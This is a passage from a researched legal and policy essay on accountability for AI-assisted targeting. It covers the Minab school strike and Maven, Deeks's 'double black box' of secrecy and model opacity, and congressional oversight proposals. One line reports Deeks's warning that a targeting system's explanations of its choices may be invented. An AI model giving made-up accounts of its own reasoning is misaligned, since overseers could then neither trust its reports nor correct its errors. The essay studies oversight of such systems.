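AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes internal findings that attributed the misidentification to human error rather than to the technology.

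Later reporting gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter summarising the investigation, reports that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag the inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The newsletter's headline goes further than this evidence, in which AI is one of several causes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in intelligence.

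EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. Both could be right, and neither would rule out human error. For example, an officer errs by trusting software to catch outdated data without knowing whether it can. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a plausible account of how human error and AI combine, in which AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

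The Pentagon could resolve much of this by releasing its findings, but it has not. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, an investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, members of Congress were demanding the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor writes that it was still secret on 26 November.

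US officials have conceded little in public. In May the head of CENTCOM told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and in June President Trump said that "mistakes are made". The UN mission asked the United States for information and a meeting but received no response.

### What each duty would add

If the United States breached its duty of precaution, it owes reparation to Iran. The International Law Commission's commentary mentions an inquiry into the causes of an accident as one possible form of satisfaction, so reparation could include an explanation. The United States might reply that its officers made a reasonable mistake. Orenstein notes that it regards an attack as lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. Testing that defence would require the secret files. Bloomberg reported, for example, that an analyst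 had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

Iran has no obvious court where it could demand those files. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a 1955 treaty that Iran had used to bring cases there.

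The duty to investigate would require the Pentagon to complete a genuine inquiry and, if the evidence justified it, to prosecute. Months of delay could count against the Pentagon, but keeping the report secret does not by itself breach IHL. Orenstein thinks the most realistic charge is dereliction of duty under US military law, which does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. A court-martial would bring some of the evidence before judges, though possibly in closed session.

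General Comment No. 36 would require the most disclosure. If the United States followed it, the Pentagon would explain why it considered the school a lawful target, how it identified the building and what Maven contributed. It would also say whether anyone had considered a less harmful alternative, publish the inquiry's findings with the necessary redactions, and give the families relevant details directly. But the comment is also the source that the United States most firmly says does not apply to the strike.

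### Proof before deployment

Every duty discussed so far depends on someone finding out afterwards what went wrong. The proof that Shoker and Dorsey demand would come before deployment, and companies would supply the information that states need for it. At Minab, Maven might have processed its data as its designers intended and still presented a school as a naval building, so Shoker and Dorsey want evaluators to examine the model together with its data and interface, the people who use it, the command structure and the pace of operations.

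Existing law requires states to take feasible precautions, and Common Article 1 supports assessing a system before fielding it. Shoker and Dorsey also argue that when technology makes additional precautions feasible, the law may expect more of the military that has it. Other measures are only proposals: independent audits, enough transparency for public scrutiny, and a general rule that a state must prove compliance to outsiders before using a system.

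Human Rights Watch also combines legal argument with calls for change. It argues from existing law that a military cannot choose a method that leaves too little time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. Its call for immediate transparency goes beyond any settled duty under IHL, although General Comment No. 36 supports part of it. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards in place, and to give victims accessible ways to obtain a remedy. The moratorium would be new, but states already have a duty to repair unlawful harm. The families in Minab, however, have no evident international forum where they can enforce that duty.

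## Ashley Deeks on secrecy, AI and oversight within the state

A state's own legislators, judges and officials have other powers even where victims and foreign governments may be unable to make it explain an attack. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, asks how such people can hold the US government to account for AI that it uses in secret. Ashley Deeks is a law professor at the University of Virginia. According to the Miller Center, a research institute at the university, she worked for ten years in the State Department's legal office. In 2021 and 2022 she was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy.

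### How the double black box works

The outer box is classification. Governments make many security decisions in secret to protect intelligence and technology from adversaries, but this secrecy also keeps the information from their own citizens. The inner box is the AI model. Even an official with access to every document about a decision may be unable to find out why the software recommended it.

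In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's Lawfare podcast *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks and her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, agree that even officials inside the outer box see only what their own work requires. For example, a Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets would not learn about a counter-terrorism operation.

In *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her argument in Just Security, Deeks describes four oversight tasks that AI makes harder. To find illegality, overseers must first uncover a secret operation and then work out whether the AI tool complied with the law. To judge whether a policy was effective, they need to know how good the predictions behind it were. Assigning fault is harder because an error may come from the algorithm. Demanding reasons is harder because officials, who could always cite classification, can now also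 say that they do not know.

Faiza Patel co-directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) gives examples from the book. She explains that government lawyers will struggle to trace a system's training data, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

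Overseers also need to know which design choices to ask about. Deeks cites an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software that enforced a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, their programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether two offences within a few miles were one violation. Proportionality is much vaguer than a speed limit, so a legislator would learn little from an assurance that a targeting tool "complies with the law" without an account of how its designers settled such questions.

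### Domestic values and international law

Deeks bases the need for oversight on what she calls public law values: legality, competence, accountability and the obligation to justify decisions. She chose procedural values because people who disagree about whether to build a system may still agree on how the government should decide. These are domestic standards for democratic government. In the Just Security summary, she does not argue that international law requires the United States to disclose anything, and she does not mention Article 36.

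A practical advantage of this foundation is that the United States would have to obey an act of Congress, even though it denies that Article 36 reflects customary international law and that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies to its strikes abroad. But public law values mainly protect the American public, so families in Iran or Iraq would benefit only if Congress chose to extend the protection to them.

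Deeks treats international law as one of the standards that the government should meet. Patel reports that the book calls for "radical transparency" about intended uses of AI and cites the Defense Department's published directive on autonomous weapons as an example. The military would explain to the public why it uses AI in its decisions and how it keeps predictive algorithms consistent with international law. Goussac and Liivoja similarly recommend publishing weapons-review procedures.

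Deeks expects little from new international agreements. In the Lawfare interview, she argues that AI is harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons, the example optimists cite. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, governments build them, and inspectors can count them, but none of this is true of AI. She thinks efforts to regulate cyber operations are a better guide. States agreed that existing law applied, disagreed about how, and added vague, non-binding norms. She expects groups of allies such as NATO to work out more specific rules on testing and senior approval, but in private.

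Patel shares much of this scepticism but takes a longer view. The UN General Assembly adopted the Covenant 18 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it took another ten years to enter into force. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a March 2026 lecture in which Deeks again said that effective oversight was more likely to come from domestic efforts.

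### Who would learn what

Deeks proposes several checks because she thinks no single one would be enough. Most would pass information between groups that have access to secrets.

| Proposal | Who would learn something | What they would learn | What the public would still not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework statute | The president and the members of Congress who receive notice | Which high-risk uses the president approved | Which uses those were, and why |
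| Reports to Congress | Oversight committees | How agencies use AI | Anything in the classified reports |
| Joint committee on AI | Its members and permanent staff | How the technology works and affects society | What the committee hears in closed session |
| Review within the executive | Officials and lawyers from several agencies | A tool's purpose, data and legal risks | The outcome, and perhaps that a review took place |
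| Pressure from allies | Allied governments and armed forces | How some US systems work | What the allies asked for and obtained |
| Pressure from US states | State and local officials | Secrets that Washington shares to get their help | Whatever they agreed to keep confidential |
| Pressure from companies | Executives and engineers | What they built and some of its uses | How the product performs in the field |

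The framework statute would follow the law on covert action, under which the president must personally approve an operation and notify Congress. Deeks would require the same for very high-risk uses of AI, with security agencies and their lawyers advising the president. By "high-risk" she mainly means tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. Whether that includes software that only proposes targets would depend on the statute's wording. The number of legislators notified would also depend on the wording, because the covert action law lets the president limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

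If Congress cannot agree on such a statute, Deeks wants it to at least require reports. Existing models include reports on offensive cyber operations and the notice presidents must give within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. A joint committee with permanent staff would give legislators their own source of expertise.

Deeks suggests that several executive agencies jointly review high-risk tools, as they did for targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden. Lawyers would advise at an early stage on whether to use machine learning at all and which data to avoid. This would serve some of the purposes of an Article 36 review, but officials outside the Pentagon would also take part. Alston's complaint about targeted killings, however, was that the rules were unpublished, and agencies could carry out a careful review on this model without disclosing anything to the public.

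Deeks's account of pressure from allies, states and companies builds on her 2020 article "Secrecy Surrogates". Surrogates can see secrets that the public cannot and can push back on the public's behalf. They have leverage because the US government needs their information, infrastructure or cooperation. An ally that fights alongside US forces can ask how a targeting system works and withhold cooperation if the answer is unsatisfactory. However, surrogates often have access only because they have promised to keep the secrets, and an ally will put its own interests first when it bargains.

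### Objections to the proposals

Patel thinks reports to Congress would improve on the current situation, but doubts that existing reporting models fit AI. A president can report a covert operation because it is a distinct event, but a system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock, so Congress would have to define which decisions or incidents require notice. Patel also asks whether legislators would receive the system's outputs, an inventory of them, case studies or simulations, and whether they could evaluate any of it.

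Deeks's proposals address part of this problem. The president could approve a type of use once instead of approving every output, and the joint committee's staff could learn to evaluate the technology. But approval in advance, like a weapons review, reveals little about what forces later do with the system, so Congress would still need reports on particular attacks.

Rozenshtein raises a different problem, which is that these measures may open the outer box of government secrecy but leave the inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, shut. Deeks concedes that Congress probably cannot open the inner box directly. She suggests that officials who expect questions about why a system chose one target over another will want systems that provide explanations. Congress could also refuse to fund a system until it became accurate enough. Threatening to withhold funding looks more useful, because Deeks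 herself warns that a system's explanations may be invented. Investigators can count wrongly chosen targets without understanding the model, provided that someone records them.

Patel is most doubtful about technology companies. Deeks acknowledges that they can make the problem worse by misrepresenting a system's reliability or refusing to share their algorithms. Patel adds that AI companies are pushing for more use of AI in national security and warning against regulation.

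Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic objected in February 2026 when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, which suggests that a company has little leverage if the government can easily replace it.

Courts may reveal more than Deeks expects. She has little hope for them because judges tend to defer to the executive on security. But in June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration, submitted in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI, that a government version of the company's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The public thus learned which model was used and the scale of its use, though no international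 duty required the disclosure.

The public would learn more from Patel's own suggestions than from most of Deeks's. Congress already requires the executive to consider declassifying important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees some intelligence gathering. The redacted versions have shown how secret surveillance programmes work. Patel would extend this approach to AI. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to compile annual inventories of security-related AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, and Patel proposes publishing unclassified summaries of these inventories. She fears that without measures this specific, "radical transparency" could produce boilerplate.

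### The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff

Internal checks can be fragile, as staff cuts at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence show. The centre, established in 2023, helps the military prevent and assess civilian harm. According to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* gives the later figure as seven, probably because it leaves out the two members of the military.

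Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The Pentagon also abandoned a database of civilian harm. The centre developed the AI assistant that was claimed to save 97 percent of the time. CENTCOM cut its own civilian-harm team from about ten people to one. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran.

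A statute requires the centre to exist, which is the legal protection that reformers usually ask for. When two senior officials asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to abolish it, the Pentagon could therefore only shrink it. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that the centre lacked many of the people and tools needed to meet the law's purposes. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the cuts may violate federal law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the statute also requires the centre to carry out specific tasks.

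The inspector general therefore exposed the problem but could not fix it. Patel had recommended in July 2025 that Congress set minimum staffing levels for offices that oversee AI. A similar minimum for the centre would have made Colby's defence much harder. Pressure from within the military may have achieved more. Bowman and Fadel (2026) report in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that by late August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration after senior officers objected to the cuts. Rose and Allam (2026) also describe the officers' advice in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

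### What Congress could demand

Even a single question can produce information. In May Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper whether his command had examined published reports that almost 40 strikes had hit Iranian schools and hospitals, and he said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend examining them and had matched only the Minab strike to US forces. A weekend is very little time for so many cases, and his answer contradicts reports by civil society groups, but it was more than CENTCOM had offered before.

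In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want legislators to ask Defense Department officials how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians. Cooper's testimony suggests starting with records. Legislators could ask whether the military can tell which strikes began with a software recommendation, and whether it keeps a record of what the operator saw.

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published by Just Security in April 2026, proposes that Congress use the annual defence spending bill to create a standing requirement for the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms were implicated in civilian harm and, if so, which ones and when. The requirement would cover software that only supported a decision. The article also calls for tests of whether algorithms refrain from recommending strikes when protected emblems such as the red cross are present.

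One of the article's examples is the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car. According to the article, software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged the car, but outsiders cannot know. The proposed rule would settle such questions without revealing how the software works, so the security objection is weaker here than for test data. The rule's main difficulty is the word "implicated", because Congress would have to say whether it covers a program that merely sorted drone footage hours before a strike.

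Congress has moved towards regulating military AI, though not towards this kind of disclosure. The Senate version of the annual defence authorization bill would require reviews of autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting before they are fielded, and a repository of their failures. The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and require the Pentagon to extend its autonomous weapons directive to software that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It could bring oversight to targeting software that US weapons reviews may miss.

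*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* finds that most of the Senate proposals would monitor technical failures and operational incidents, but few specifically require reports of civilian harm. If software worked as designed but helped select a school as a target, the incident might never be reported.

None of these provisions was law by mid-October 2026. The full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers then have to agree on a single text, which they usually vote on in December or January. The Senate's defence spending bill, which could be used to pass the disclosure rule, was still a committee draft on 15 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).
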